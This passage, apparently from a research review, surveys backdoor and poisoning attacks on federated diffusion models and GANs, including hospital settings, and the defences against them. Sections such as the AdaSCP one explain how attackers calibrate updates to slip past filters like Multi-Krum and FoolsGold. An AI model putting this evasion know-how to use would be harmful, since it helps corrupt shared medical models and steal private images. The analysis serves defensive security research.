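$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\delta\big)$$

The blend weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The network still has to estimate $\epsilon$, and the same batches also contain ordinary examples. At the last timesteps almost nothing remains of $x_0$, so the network receives noise with the trigger visible in it. It learns to turn this noise into the planted image while still turning ordinary noise into ordinary images.

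The blend weight has to be moderate. If it is close to 1, the trigger is so faint that the network confuses triggered noise with clean noise. If it is close to 0, little randomness is left, and traces of the trigger remain in the finished picture. A trigger that covers only a small patch of the noise also needs a moderate weight. When Chen and colleagues made the patch completely white, with no noise in it, the error on a planted CIFAR-10 image rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024.

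With the noise left in, the model reproduced the planted image almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.00001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0001 on CelebA. The Trojan barely reduced the quality of the model's other output, which had an FID of 4.61 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.60 for a model that had the same extra training without the Trojan.

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduces the other attack, BadDiffusion. In its best-known example, a face generator produces a picture of a cat whenever the starting noise contains a pair of glasses. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 5% of the training images was enough in most tests, and fine-tuning a clean public model worked better than training a new one. BadDiffusion works with the standard image-generation procedure, whereas TrojDiff's attacker runs a modified one that corrects for the trigger at every step. *BackdoorDM*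 (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, lists later attacks that also target models that take text prompts.

Chou and colleagues found by accident that the backdoor stops working if the user's software limits the estimated image to valid pixel values at every denoising step. Image quality stays about the same. They doubted that this defense would survive an adaptive attacker. It doesn't prevent data theft, because the thief runs the software and can leave the limit out.

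### A separate trigger for every image

Both of these attacks plant a single target, and stealing one image is rarely worth the effort. An attacker who wants a thousand images needs a different trigger for each one, and the network must be able to distinguish them.

Gan and colleagues build them from small patches placed on a grid, a scheme they call ComboTs (combinatorial triggers). On a 32×32 image, taking every second pixel and leaving out the border gives 15 rows of 15 positions, or 225. If each trigger were a single patch, that would be the limit. But a trigger made of two patches can use any of the 225 positions for the first and any of the other 224 for the second. The order doesn't matter, so the number of triggers is

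$$\frac{225 \times 224}{2} = 25{,}200 .$$

Three patches give about 1.87 million possible triggers, slightly below the "2 million" in the paper. Every trigger uses the same patches, so the network only has to learn to detect where they are. Single-pixel patches got lost in the noise, and large patches covered so much of it that the restored images got worse.

A grid also suits a thief who can't take files home. Nobody could remember a thousand random patterns, but a thief who knows the grid can go through the pairs in a fixed order.

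Gan and colleagues found that each additional image makes the attack harder, because the network must store all the images in weights it also needs for its normal work. This limits the theft more than the number of triggers does.

### Why scaling the update is not enough

TrojDiff and BadDiffusion assume an attacker who trains the whole model. A malicious federated client has to get its changes past the server, and the changes then have to survive updates from the other clients, who train without the trigger and keep weakening them.

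If the malicious client only trains on triggered images and sends the result, averaging dilutes the effect. On CIFAR-10, the shared model's error on the private images was 0.1428 before the attack, the error expected for unrelated pictures. After 300 rounds of this data poisoning under plain averaging, it was still 0.1226.

Model replacement, an older attack on classifiers, compensates for the dilution. With five equally weighted clients, the attacker multiplies its update $m$ by five, and the average becomes

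$$\frac{5m + h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4}{5} = m + \frac{h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4}{5} .$$

Late in training, the honest updates $h_i$ are small, so the new shared model is almost identical to the attacker's. The attack worked very well under plain averaging, with an error of 0.0069.

Starting with a large multiplier works badly against a server that compares updates. When Gan and colleagues tried it, the malicious update lay about 6.7 times as far away as a typical honest one. Krum and Multi-Krum rejected such updates, and the error stayed at its pre-attack level. FoolsGold accepted the update, and the model collapsed, with an FID of 460. FoolsGold probably reduced the weights of the four honest clients because they resembled one another. The attacker's share of the average was then probably well above a fifth, which made a fivefold update far too large.

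The server is less likely to reject a smaller update, but the attack then works more slowly. One rival attack keeps its update within a fixed distance of the shared model. On CIFAR-10 it ended with an error between 0.122 and 0.124 under all six aggregation rules, which Gan and colleagues attribute to the update being accepted but having too little effect. The attacker needs the largest multiplier that the server will accept, and that depends on a rule the attacker cannot see.

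### What the returned model reveals

Gan and colleagues' answer is AdaSCP, short for Adaptive Scale Critical Parameters. It makes two changes to model replacement.

One is to train only the weights that matter most. AdaSCP estimates how much the loss would change if each group of weights were removed, using the timesteps at which the loss is highest, and leaves the low-scoring groups unchanged. This makes the update only a little less conspicuous, because the "critical" weights in the experiments were about 80% of the model.

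The other change is to set the multiplier from feedback. The attacker picks one unimportant weight as an indicator, magnifies its own change to that weight, and looks at what happens to it in the next shared model. Suppose that ordinary training would lead every client to change this weight by the same small amount $u$. Four clients send $u$ and the attacker sends $k$ times as much, so the average is

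$$\frac{4u + ku}{5} = \frac{u(4+k)}{5} .$$

With $k = 101$, the weight moves by $21u$ if the server accepts the update and by $u$ if the server rejects it. The attacker knows $k$, and knows $u$ from its own training.

The number also shows how much the update counted. Let $s$ be the attacker's share of the average and $f$ the published change divided by $u$. Then $f = (1-s) + sk$, which rearranges to

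$$\frac{1}{s} = \frac{k-1}{f-1} .$$

| What the server did | Change in the published weight | Attacker's estimate of $1/s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged all five updates | $21u$ | 100/20 = 5 |
| Averaged four, including the attacker's | $26u$ | 100/25 = 4 |
| Used only the attacker's update | $101u$ | 100/100 = 1 |
| Rejected the attacker's update | $u$ | 100/0, no finite answer |

The server can keep its filtering rule secret, but it has to send clients the resulting model to run the training, and they can tell from that model what the filter did.

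The estimate is also the multiplier that model replacement needs. A client that counts for a quarter of the average has to multiply its update by four. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, plain averaging gives a target of 4.54 on CIFAR-10 and 3.60 on CelebA, both consistent with the inverse of the attacker's share of the data. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's client held 11,020 of the 50,000 images, and 50,000 divided by 11,020 is 4.54.

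The derivation depends on all clients changing the indicator by about the same amount. AdaSCP therefore looks for a weight whose gradient and curvature are both close to zero on ordinary data, so that each client's training barely changes it and magnifying it does little harm to the images. Clients will still differ somewhat, which is why $k$ has to be large. Suppose there are 5 clients and the honest ones change the weight by $0.9u$ instead of $u$. The attacker would estimate 5.02 clients with $k=101$, but 8.3 with $k=2$.

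Errors matter most when the server rejects the update, because $f-1$ is then close to zero and the estimate can be hugely positive or negative. AdaSCP treats any estimate that is negative or more than twice the number of clients as a rejection. After a rejection it lowers the multiplier, and after an acceptance it moves the multiplier part of the way towards the estimate. It also records which multipliers the server accepted and rejected, so that the multiplier doesn't swing between extremes.

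Most of the benefit comes from the feedback. Gan and colleagues added the components one at a time on CIFAR-10 and averaged the error over six aggregation rules. Model replacement gave an error of 0.149. Training only the critical weights lowered this to 0.130, mainly because of a drop under one rule. Setting the multiplier from the indicator reduced it to 0.074, and smoothing the multiplier reduced it to 0.066.

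The indicator itself comes from 3DFed, an attack on classifiers that needs several colluding clients. AdaSCP manages with one.

### Which defences held

The experiments used five clients, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to steal 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 (32×32 pixels), 500 faces from CelebA (64×64) and 50 bedrooms from LSUN (256×256). The main tests used non-IID data. Each attack started from an already well-trained model and ran for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 150 on the other two. For each trigger, Gan and colleagues generated 20 images from different noise and measured the mean squared error against the private original.

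The aggregation rules were plain averaging, four of the robust rules described earlier (RFA uses the geometric median), and Multi-metrics, a 2023 method that filters updates using several distance measures at once. Lower errors mean a more successful theft.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10, fixed multiplier | CIFAR-10, AdaSCP | CelebA, AdaSCP | LSUN, AdaSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.0069 | 0.0117 | 0.0082 | 0.0544 |
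| FoolsGold | 0.3124 | 0.0129 | 0.0103 | 0.0554 |
| Multi-metrics | 0.1685 | 0.0328 | 0.0104 | 0.0623 |
| Krum | 0.1454 | 0.0861 | 0.0367 | 0.1634 |
| RFA | 0.1194 | 0.1233 | 0.1029 | 0.1162 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.1426 | 0.1271 | 0.1312 | 0.1131 |
| Model before the attack | 0.1428 | 0.1428 | 0.1507 | 0.2594 |

**FoolsGold and Multi-metrics failed.** AdaSCP got nearly the same results against FoolsGold as against no defence, which is expected with a lone attacker. Multi-metrics did slightly better on CIFAR-10, but the average of 0.0328 is hard to interpret because every image could have come out somewhat blurred, or four in five could have come out well and the rest not at all.

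**RFA and Multi-Krum resisted the attack throughout these tests.** Gan and colleagues describe backdoors as almost ineffective once the error passes 0.1, and on CIFAR-10 both rules kept it above 0.12, about the level of the failed attacks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other random splits of the data, the average error on CelebA under Multi-Krum was 0.1507, the same as before the attack.

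**Krum's results were mixed.** Whenever Krum picks the attacker's update, the attacker determines the whole model. The theft partly succeeded on the two smaller datasets, but it also badly damaged the CIFAR-10 model, raising its FID from 6 to 31.

Against RFA, AdaSCP did worse than the fixed multiplier on all three datasets. This is because RFA uses the geometric median, which weights each update in inverse proportion to its distance from the result. An update five times as far away gets about a fifth of the weight, so its total influence stays roughly the same. A larger multiplier therefore achieves very little, and there is little to optimise using feedback.

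The weaker rules still failed when the data was evenly distributed. In IID tests on CIFAR-10, RFA and Multi-Krum again kept the error near 0.13, but Multi-metrics let through both AdaSCP, with an error of 0.0203, and the crude fixed multiplier, with an error of 0.0047.

Multi-Krum held off the attack only temporarily. In a longer run on non-IID CIFAR-10, AdaSCP reached an error of 0.0088 by round 1,500, lower than it achieved against plain averaging in 300 rounds. The slower attack also did less damage to image quality, with an FID of 8.55 compared with 24 under FoolsGold. Multi-Krum apparently forced the attacker to use a small multiplier, but the small contributions accumulated over the longer run.

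Gan and colleagues predict that RFA would also fail eventually, but they don't report a longer run that tests this. They cite a fall in error when they added the last component of AdaSCP. Under RFA the error fell from 0.1254 to 0.1233, but results varied by about 0.013 across data splits. It is therefore unclear whether RFA would hold up for 1,500 rounds.

The stolen images also varied in quality. Assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, which fits the errors before the attack, an error of 0.0082 on CelebA means a typical pixel is off by 9% of the full range. On LSUN, a typical pixel is off by 23% even without a defence, and with only 50 images. The claim that thousands of images are at risk is based mainly on small pictures.

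### How favourable the tests were to the attacker

One malicious client in five is plausible for a handful of hospitals, but not for a model trained on thousands of phones. Gan and colleagues also tried eight and ten clients, and the error rose only to about 0.018. But they tested these larger groups only with plain averaging, so there is no evidence on how a smaller share of malicious clients would fare against a filter.

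The attacker also took part in every round up to the end, which matters because the planted images fade. When Gan and colleagues continued training a successfully attacked model with honest clients, the error passed 0.1 after about 100 rounds. Images planted from a phone that the server selects once in several hundred rounds would probably fade between selections. An attacker at a hospital that contributes every round can keep refreshing them until the model is released.

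The main tests left out clipping and added noise, the two ingredients of differential privacy. Both would interfere with the indicator, because clipping shrinks it along with the rest of the update and noise can easily drown out a weight that hardly moves. Gan and colleagues excluded them because they found that both undermine the training of diffusion models, as the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also reports. In their trial, clipping during the initial training raised the FID from 6.24 to 80.82. AdaSCP has therefore defeated several defences that compare distances, but it has not defeated clipping or noise, which its designers expect to stop it.

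The theft also shows up in the FID, which AdaSCP raised by an average of 10.3 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CelebA across the six rules. A server that tracked the FID against a suitable reference set would notice the CIFAR-10 increase, but it couldn't tell from the score alone that someone was stealing images.

### Finding the indicator or the triggers

Gan and colleagues suggest four directions for defence. The first is to strengthen Multi-Krum, for instance with thresholds that adapt during training. That might delay the attack further, but the longer run gives little reason to rely on Multi-Krum alone.

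Their second suggestion is to look for the indicator. A server could identify the weights that barely move in normal training and check whether one client changes any of them far more than the others do. The coordinate-wise median would do this automatically. If the five clients send $u$, $u$, $u$, $u$ and $101u$, the median is $u$, and the attacker always sees a rejection. Gan and colleagues did not test the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean. An attacker who expected such a check could use a smaller $k$ and spread it over many weights, though each weight would then give a less reliable reading. Hiding the indicator would also remove only the feedback, so an attacker could still guess a moderate multiplier and keep to it.

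The third is to continue training on clean data until the planted images fade. This works only if the attacker has left, because extra rounds help a malicious client that is still taking part, as the Multi-Krum run showed. The server would need its own data or a group of clients it trusts for the last hundred rounds, and federated learning exists largely because such data are hard to get.

A server could also inspect the finished model before releasing it. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes PureDiffusion, which reconstructs a hidden trigger by searching for a pattern that shifts the denoising process and always leads to the same image. It is unclear how well this would work on a model with a thousand triggers, each leading to a different image.

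If the server guessed that the attacker was using pairs of patches, it could try all 25,200 pairs. Generating four images for each pair would produce about 100,000 images, twice as many as Gan and colleagues generated for a single FID score on CIFAR-10. A pair that gives the same picture from four different samples of noise is almost certainly a trigger. But an attacker who knew about this search could use three patches or some other shape.

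Later work on feedback attacks has mostly studied classifiers. In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) present a defence prompted by 3DFed, whose indicator they say makes existing defences ineffective. Nobody appears to have independently replicated AdaSCP or tested a defence against it so far.

### Releasing images without the model

The fourth proposal is to keep the model private and release only the images it generates. The triggers are in the starting noise, so an outsider who can't choose the noise can't use them. This proposal depends less than the other three on how the attacker behaves during training, because it blocks the last step of the theft, retrieving the hidden images. It would stop AdaSCP as published, which needs both the chosen noise and its own procedure for generating images.

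Restricting access to the shared model conflicts with the purpose of many federations, which train a model so that everyone can have it. Even if the insider's copy is locked inside the same secure system as the data, the other clients have copies too, and an accomplice at a less careful organisation could take one out.

The service must also block every other way for users to enter a trigger. Chou and colleagues showed that a backdoored diffusion model also produces its target when it repairs a damaged picture that contains the trigger. A service that edits users' photographs would therefore give the attacker another way to retrieve the private images. An attacker could also tie the images to unusual phrases in text prompts instead of patterns in the noise.

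Experiments on other kinds of models show how much an outsider can extract through queries alone. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) considers the same insider as Gan and colleagues, one who can alter the training but can't export data, but limits the outsider to sending inputs to the finished model and reading its answers. Each trigger encodes the location of a fragment of training data, such as "the red part of patch 4 of image 110 in class 33", and the model answers with that fragment. An image classifier reproduced 5,000 of its training images with an SSIM of 0.915, while its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 9 percentage points. A model that outlines tumours in brain scans reproduced its entire training set of about 3,000 images, with a 4% loss in performance. A language model returned complete training texts, one per query.

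Those models were not trained by a federation with a filter, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would get past a server. They show that withholding a model's weights is not enough if users can send it arbitrary inputs. Luzon and colleagues could detect their own triggers by using a simple check for images with unusual entropy (roughly, how irregular the pixels are), but they expect later attackers to design less obvious ones.

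A service can leak training images even if it accepts no input beyond a request for another image. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that diffusion models memorise some individual training images and reproduce them without any planted trigger, and that they do so more than comparable GANs. Without triggers, however, the attacker can't choose which images to take and has to search through many outputs to find them.

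## Backdoors in GANs trained across hospitals

When hospitals train an image generator together, they often want its images more than the model. Outside researchers can rarely get enough real scans. A representative US collection for lung screening holds 54,000 CT images, or 0.06% of the number taken in the country each year, according to *Mining multi-center heterogeneous medical data with distributed synthetic learning*. Privacy rules and ethics reviews make it hard to pool more. Several hospitals could help fill the gap by training a GAN on all their data and releasing its synthetic images for others to train diagnostic models on.

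Keeping the model private and releasing only generated images makes it harder to steal data through triggers, but one dishonest hospital could still make the generator produce bad images for everyone. The people who use those images have no originals to compare them with.

Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, showed that one malicious client can plant a backdoor by altering only its own data. Four clients each train a generator and a discriminator, and they send only the generator to the server to protect patients' images. Jin and Li assume that trusted hardware runs the training code, so the attacker can't multiply its update or report false numbers. Instead, it pastes the same 16×16-pixel square of random colours into the bottom-right corner of all its 256×256 training images, covering 0.39% of each image.

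### How a small square ruins the generator

1. The malicious client's discriminator has to tell real images, which all contain the square, from generated ones, which don't. It only needs to look at the corner. In Jin and Li's experiments, its loss fell almost to zero at the very start of training, while the honest clients' losses fluctuated as usual.
2. This discriminator rejects every generated image, however realistic the rest of it is. Its scores therefore tell the generator nothing about what diseased skin looks like.
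3. The client's generator then gets either very little guidance or the wrong guidance. If it minimises $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, the training signal is proportional to $D(G(z))$, so a score of 0.001 gives a signal 500 times weaker than a score of 0.5. If it maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead, the signal stays strong but rewards whatever raises the score, which is the square.
4. The server gives this generator a quarter of the weight in the average and sends the result to all four clients.
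5. The honest clients' discriminators have never seen the square on a real image, so their training pushes the generator away from it. In the next round, the malicious client pushes back.

The generator collapsed when trained with an ordinary GAN loss, and its images no longer looked like skin lesions. A more stable loss let it produce recognisable lesions, some with the square visible in the corner.

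Jin and Li call this a backdoor because they borrowed the patch from backdoor attacks on classifiers. But the attack is closer to data poisoning, because the damage appears in ordinary output, while a backdoor normally stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) built a generator with a hidden backdoor, which makes normal images from ordinary random inputs and the attacker's chosen image from a secret one. Their attacker trains or alters the whole model before supplying it to the victim, which Jin and Li's attacker cannot do.

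### What the attack did to images and diagnoses

The 2022 experiments used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC dataset, with 1,000 images per client and 200 rounds of training. The attack raised the FID from 122 to 394. Even the score without the attack is poor by the standards of large image generators, partly because the dataset is so small.

In *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2023) extended the work to GANs that generate images for a requested diagnosis. They used about 3,300 skin images and 5,856 chest X-rays, again split evenly among four clients, and tried squares of up to 64×64 pixels. The X-ray attacker used a plain white square. The strongest attack on the skin images raised LPIPS, the perceptual distance from real images, by 54% for benign lesions.

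A larger square did not always do more harm. The 32×32 square did the most damage on skin images, and the 64×64 square did the most on X-rays. Jin and Li explain that the square affects the shared generator only indirectly, through the malicious client's discriminator. Once that discriminator can spot the square easily, making it bigger may add little further harm.

They also trained classifiers to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones and healthy chests from those with pneumonia. Each classifier was trained on between 1 and 500 real images per class, with or without 1,000 synthetic ones per class. Good synthetic images helped most when real ones were scarce. With a single real skin image per class, they raised accuracy from 50% (chance) to 73%.

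Training a classifier with images from the attacked generator could be worse than using no generated images. It gave the lowest accuracy on X-rays however many real images the classifier had, and on skin images once there were more than 200 real images per class. A hospital with a reasonable amount of its own data would have done better to ignore the shared generator.

### Detecting the attacker and restraining the discriminator

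Jin and Li's server-side defence, which they later named FedDetect, relies on the malicious client's generator having an unusually high loss. Each client reports its generator loss along with its weights. After ten warm-up rounds, the server runs an isolation forest, an outlier detector that repeatedly cuts the range of losses at random points and counts the cuts needed to separate each client from the rest. If the losses are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, the first cut has a 95% chance of landing between 1.2 and 5.0 and isolating the last client.

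A flagged client loses weight in the average, and the penalty grows with each flag. On skin images, the server multiplied the weight by 0.9 after the first flag, by 0.9² after the second, and so on. An attacker that starts with a quarter of the total weight would have about 6% after five flags and 0.1% after ten. The published procedure has no way for a client to regain weight, so an honest hospital with unusual patients could also lose its influence permanently.

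The other defence changes local training instead of looking for attackers. It aims to stop any discriminator from relying so heavily on one small feature. Each client uses a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), whose discriminator gives an unbounded score instead of a probability. The penalty discourages sharp changes in the score when the image changes slightly. If it worked perfectly, altering the 16×16 square could move the score at most a sixteenth as far as altering every pixel by the same amount could. The generator would therefore still get useful guidance about the rest of the image.

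| Training on skin images | FID | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary loss | 122 | Normal |
| Attack, no defence | 394 | Fully corrupted |
| Attack, server detection | 132 | Mostly recovered |
| Attack, WGAN-GP | 110 | Good, but square visible in some |
| Attack, both defences | 103 | Good, no visible square |

WGAN-GP's FID score under attack is better than the ordinary GAN's score without one, even though the square is still visible in some images, so FID can't show whether the attack has stopped. Jin and Li did not report WGAN-GP's score without an attack, and they also changed the optimiser and the normalisation layers when they switched to WGAN-GP. Much of the improvement may come from better training in general, as they suggest.

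The 2023 study dropped WGAN-GP and compared FedDetect with other defences. On skin images, FedDetect brought the average LPIPS to 0.74, close to the 0.70 of an unattacked model. Fine-tuning the finished generator on clean images gave 0.84, and flipping or rotating the training images gave 0.85. A form of robust aggregation that reverses a weight's update when too few clients agree on its direction gave 1.00. The X-ray results were similar, with 0.41 for FedDetect and at least 0.64 for the others.

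These results don't show that robust aggregation fails on GANs in general. Jin and Li did not test the median or Krum, and they did not report how their chosen rule performs without an attacker. The rule itself may have harmed the generator.

### An attacker who keeps its loss normal

Jin and Li's attacker does not try to hide. A defence-aware attacker would keep its generator loss within the range of the honest clients' losses, and how hard that is depends mainly on the trusted hardware.

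Without trusted hardware, an attacker can easily fake the reported loss by training a second GAN on clean images and sending that GAN's loss with the poisoned generator. This takes extra computing time but doesn't weaken the attack. The server can't check the reported loss because it depends on the discriminator, which never leaves the client. Some federations also share the discriminator, as Kamran, Hussain and colleagues (2025) do for retinal images in *FedGAN*. Their server could estimate the loss itself, but it would also hold the network that handles patients' images directly.

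An attacker that controls its own training code can also ignore WGAN-GP and train an ordinary discriminator. It could also train a hidden backdoor like Rawat and colleagues' into its generator while training its discriminator on clean images. The generator would behave normally on ordinary inputs, so even an accurate report of its loss might look unremarkable. It is unclear whether such a backdoor would survive averaging with three honest generators.

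With trusted hardware, the attacker has to lower its real loss, and the obvious way is to put the square on fewer images. Suppose it marks a share $p$ of them. Suppose too that the generator matches real images in every other respect but doesn't yet draw the square. An ideal discriminator scores an image by how common it is among real images compared with generated ones, so it gives every generated image

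$$D = \frac{1-p}{(1-p)+1} = \frac{1-p}{2-p} .$$

The generator loss in Jin and Li's formula, $\log(1-D)$, is then $-\log(2-p)$.

| Attacker's images with the square | Discriminator's score | Generator loss | Square's share of all four clients' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.47 | −0.64 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.33 | −0.41 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Real discriminators are not ideal and their losses fluctuate, but the calculation shows why marking every image is conspicuous. An attacker who marks one image in ten would probably be hard to tell apart from the honest clients, but would no longer cause the collapse that was the purpose of the original attack. A generator that reproduced the combined data faithfully would draw the square on one image in forty, and the lesions would look normal.

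That might be enough for a different attacker. An attacker who put the square only on malignant lesions could teach the generator to draw it only there, and a classifier trained on the synthetic images could then learn to treat the square as a sign of cancer. The classifier would have a true backdoor, even though the attacker never tampered with it directly. WGAN-GP might even help this attacker by keeping training stable enough for the generator to learn the square. A client could also change the labels instead of the images, as in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026).

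The attacker also has more room when the honest losses vary more. Jin and Li divided each dataset among the clients at random, which makes honest hospitals look alike and outliers easy to find. Real hospitals differ in their scanners and patients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) shows that a performance check can mislead when data are non-IID. In 100 rounds of training an image classifier, 28 of 100 honest participants submitted at least one model that did no better than guessing.

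The same paper describes a general method for evading a known detector. The attacker adds the detector's own measure of abnormality to its training loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{abnormal}}$$

A lower $\alpha$ makes the update look more normal but puts less weight on the attack. On a word-prediction model, training for both goals at once worked better than training the backdoor first and then enlarging the update as far as the detector allowed. An attacker who can change their training code could use FedDetect's loss as the measure of abnormality.

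*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) tested a defence for classifiers against attackers trained to evade its detector. The attackers' success rate stayed at about 7% or less on evenly distributed handwriting data. Nobody appears to have tested Jin and Li's defences in this way.

Recent work on monitoring losses has the same gap. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) flags clients whose reported loss changes too much or too little between rounds. With one malicious client in five, this raised a digit classifier's accuracy from 41% to 84%. But the attacker's false reports contained abrupt spikes, and an attacker who knew the rule would instead report a smoothly falling loss.

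### Security tests on synthetic CT scans

Hospitals also train models together to convert one kind of scan into another. *A privacy-preserving federated learning framework for generalizable CBCT to synthetic CT translation* mentions FedMed-GAN, which converts between types of brain MRI, and FedSynthCT-Brain, which turns an MRI into a synthetic CT scan. Synthetic CT can spare radiotherapy patients an extra scan. Doctors calculate the radiation dose from CT values, measured in Hounsfield units, so a synthetic scan that looks right but has the wrong values could lead to the wrong dose.

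*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of attack on FedSynthCT-Brain, which is a U-Net, not a GAN. Four hospitals with a total of 79 patients took part in the federation, and a fifth, with 23 patients, was used only for testing.

Gradient inversion recovered the rough shape of the head but no identifiable detail, with an SSIM of about 0.16, even though each gradient came from a single image slice. Raggio and colleagues used only DLG, which also did badly on diffusion models that GIDM could invert, so its failure is little evidence that stronger attacks would fail too.

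**Membership inference** was far more successful. In this attack, the server already has a patient's scans and tests whether a particular hospital trained on them. It computes the gradient those scans would produce and checks whether it is closer in direction to that hospital's update than to the other hospitals' updates. The attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a scan from the training set above one from outside it, was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing.

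Secure aggregation hid the individual updates and lowered the attack's AUC to between 0.46 and 0.56 at three hospitals, with no noticeable loss of image quality. At the fourth, the AUC fell to 0.23, which Raggio and colleagues count as near random. But an attacker could reverse the attack's predictions there and get an AUC of 0.77. The result may be due to chance, because that hospital had only 15 patients, but it needs checking before anyone concludes that secure aggregation solved the problem there.

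**Data poisoning** replaced part of one hospital's images with random noise. The table shows the average error in Hounsfield units at the fifth hospital, under plain averaging and the coordinate-wise median. Both versions used FedProx, which keeps each client's model close to the shared one.

| Poisoned hospital | Noise | Plain averaging | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 107 | 109 |
| A (15 patients) | 100% | 192 | 115 |
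| B (14 patients) | 100% | 223 | 111 |
| C (21 patients) | 100% | 624 | 124 |
| D (29 patients) | 100% | 787 | 131 |
| D (29 patients) | 50% | 207 | 114 |
| D (29 patients) | 10% | 121 | 109 |

The median stopped most of the damage, but when hospital D's data was pure noise, the error at hospital C was still nearly 30 units above normal.

Raggio and colleagues warn that an attacker who adds only 10% noise could go unnoticed, because it may look like an ordinary difference between scanners. Their figures suggest that such an attacker would do very little of the damage that heavier noise does. With median aggregation, 10% noise never raised the average error at another hospital by more than 7 units. Plain averaging sometimes did better than the median at this noise level, but at hospitals C and D it also did better without an attack.

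But random noise is a crude attack. An attacker who knew the rule could shift all its CT values slightly in one direction, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling out. Raggio and colleagues point out that routine quality checks look mainly for plausible anatomy and could miss a small, consistent shift. With four clients, the median of each weight is the midpoint of the two middle values, so a lone attacker can move it only within the range of the honest hospitals' values. Nobody has measured how large a shift this would allow in the finished scans.

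Small federations also have fewer defences to choose from. Krum's guarantee against one attacker requires at least five clients, and the studies by Jin and Li and by Raggio and colleagues each had four. Secure aggregation and the median are hard to combine, because a server that receives only the sum of the updates can't take their median. Raggio and colleagues tested them separately. RFA works with secure aggregation, and FedDetect might too, since its server needs only one loss value per client and trusted hardware could apply the weights before encryption.

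## False labels in a federated conditional GAN

Jin and Li's later experiments used generators that make an image for a requested diagnosis. Such a generator is a conditional GAN, a design that Mirza and Osindero introduced in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Both networks receive a label $y$, such as "benign" or "the digit 2", along with their usual input:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log D(x \mid y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid y) \mid y))]$$

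The discriminator is now trained to detect whether $x$ is a real image of class $y$, so it should reject even a perfect picture of a 3 if it is labeled 2. But it learns what a 2 looks like only from the images that clients label as 2, so a client that labels its 3s as 2s trains the shared generator to draw 3s when the requested class is 2.

*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies an attack in which a malicious client relabels its images of a source class as a target class, then trains as usual. The client doesn't alter the images or add a trigger. In a stronger version, it also counts each relabelled image several times. The attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, its loss and the list of labels. The server runs plain federated averaging with no defence.

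### How much of the class is false

The attack has four ingredients:

- $\alpha$ is the share of clients that are malicious.
- $p$ is the probability that a malicious client relabels a given source image.
- $r$ is the weight it gives to relabelled images, where 1 is normal.
- $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ are the shares of all images that truly belong to the source and target classes.

The false images add $\Delta = \alpha p r \Pi_s$ to the target class. If $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of the two classes, the generator learns a mixture for the target label:

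$$\tilde P_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta}{\Pi_t + \Delta}$$

The poisoning strength $\beta$ is the share of false images in the class. When the two classes are equally common, it simplifies to $\beta = \alpha p r/(1+\alpha p r)$.

Suppose 50 clients each hold 100 twos and 100 threes, and five of them label all their threes as twos. The training data then contain 5,000 real twos and 500 mislabelled threes, so $\beta$ is 500/5,500, or 0.091. If the mislabelled threes are weighted fivefold, they count as 2,500, and $\beta$ rises to 0.333.

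The formula approximates federated averaging as training on data pooled at the server. It also slightly overstates the effect of the weighting. In the published procedure, each client divides its loss by the total weight of its images, so increasing the weight of one class reduces the relative weight of the others. With ten equally common classes, the fivefold attack would give a $\beta$ of about 0.27.

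### Why the change might be hard to see

Shah and Ghosh measure the attack with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. $KL(P\|Q)$ takes samples from $P$, asks how many times likelier each one is under $P$ than under $Q$, and averages the logarithms of the answers. It is zero if the distributions are identical. Their two lemmas, for small $\beta$, are

$$KL(P_s\|\tilde P_t) = KL(P_s\|P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2 + O(\beta^2)$$

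$$KL(P_t\|\tilde P_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\,\chi^2 + O(\beta^3)$$

Here $\chi^2 = \int P_s^2/P_t - 1$, which is large when the source class contains images that almost never occur in the target class. The first lemma shows that the attack moves the generator's output for the target label towards the wrong class in proportion to $\beta$. The second shows that the output's distance from the true class, which a defender might measure, grows only with the square of $\beta$.

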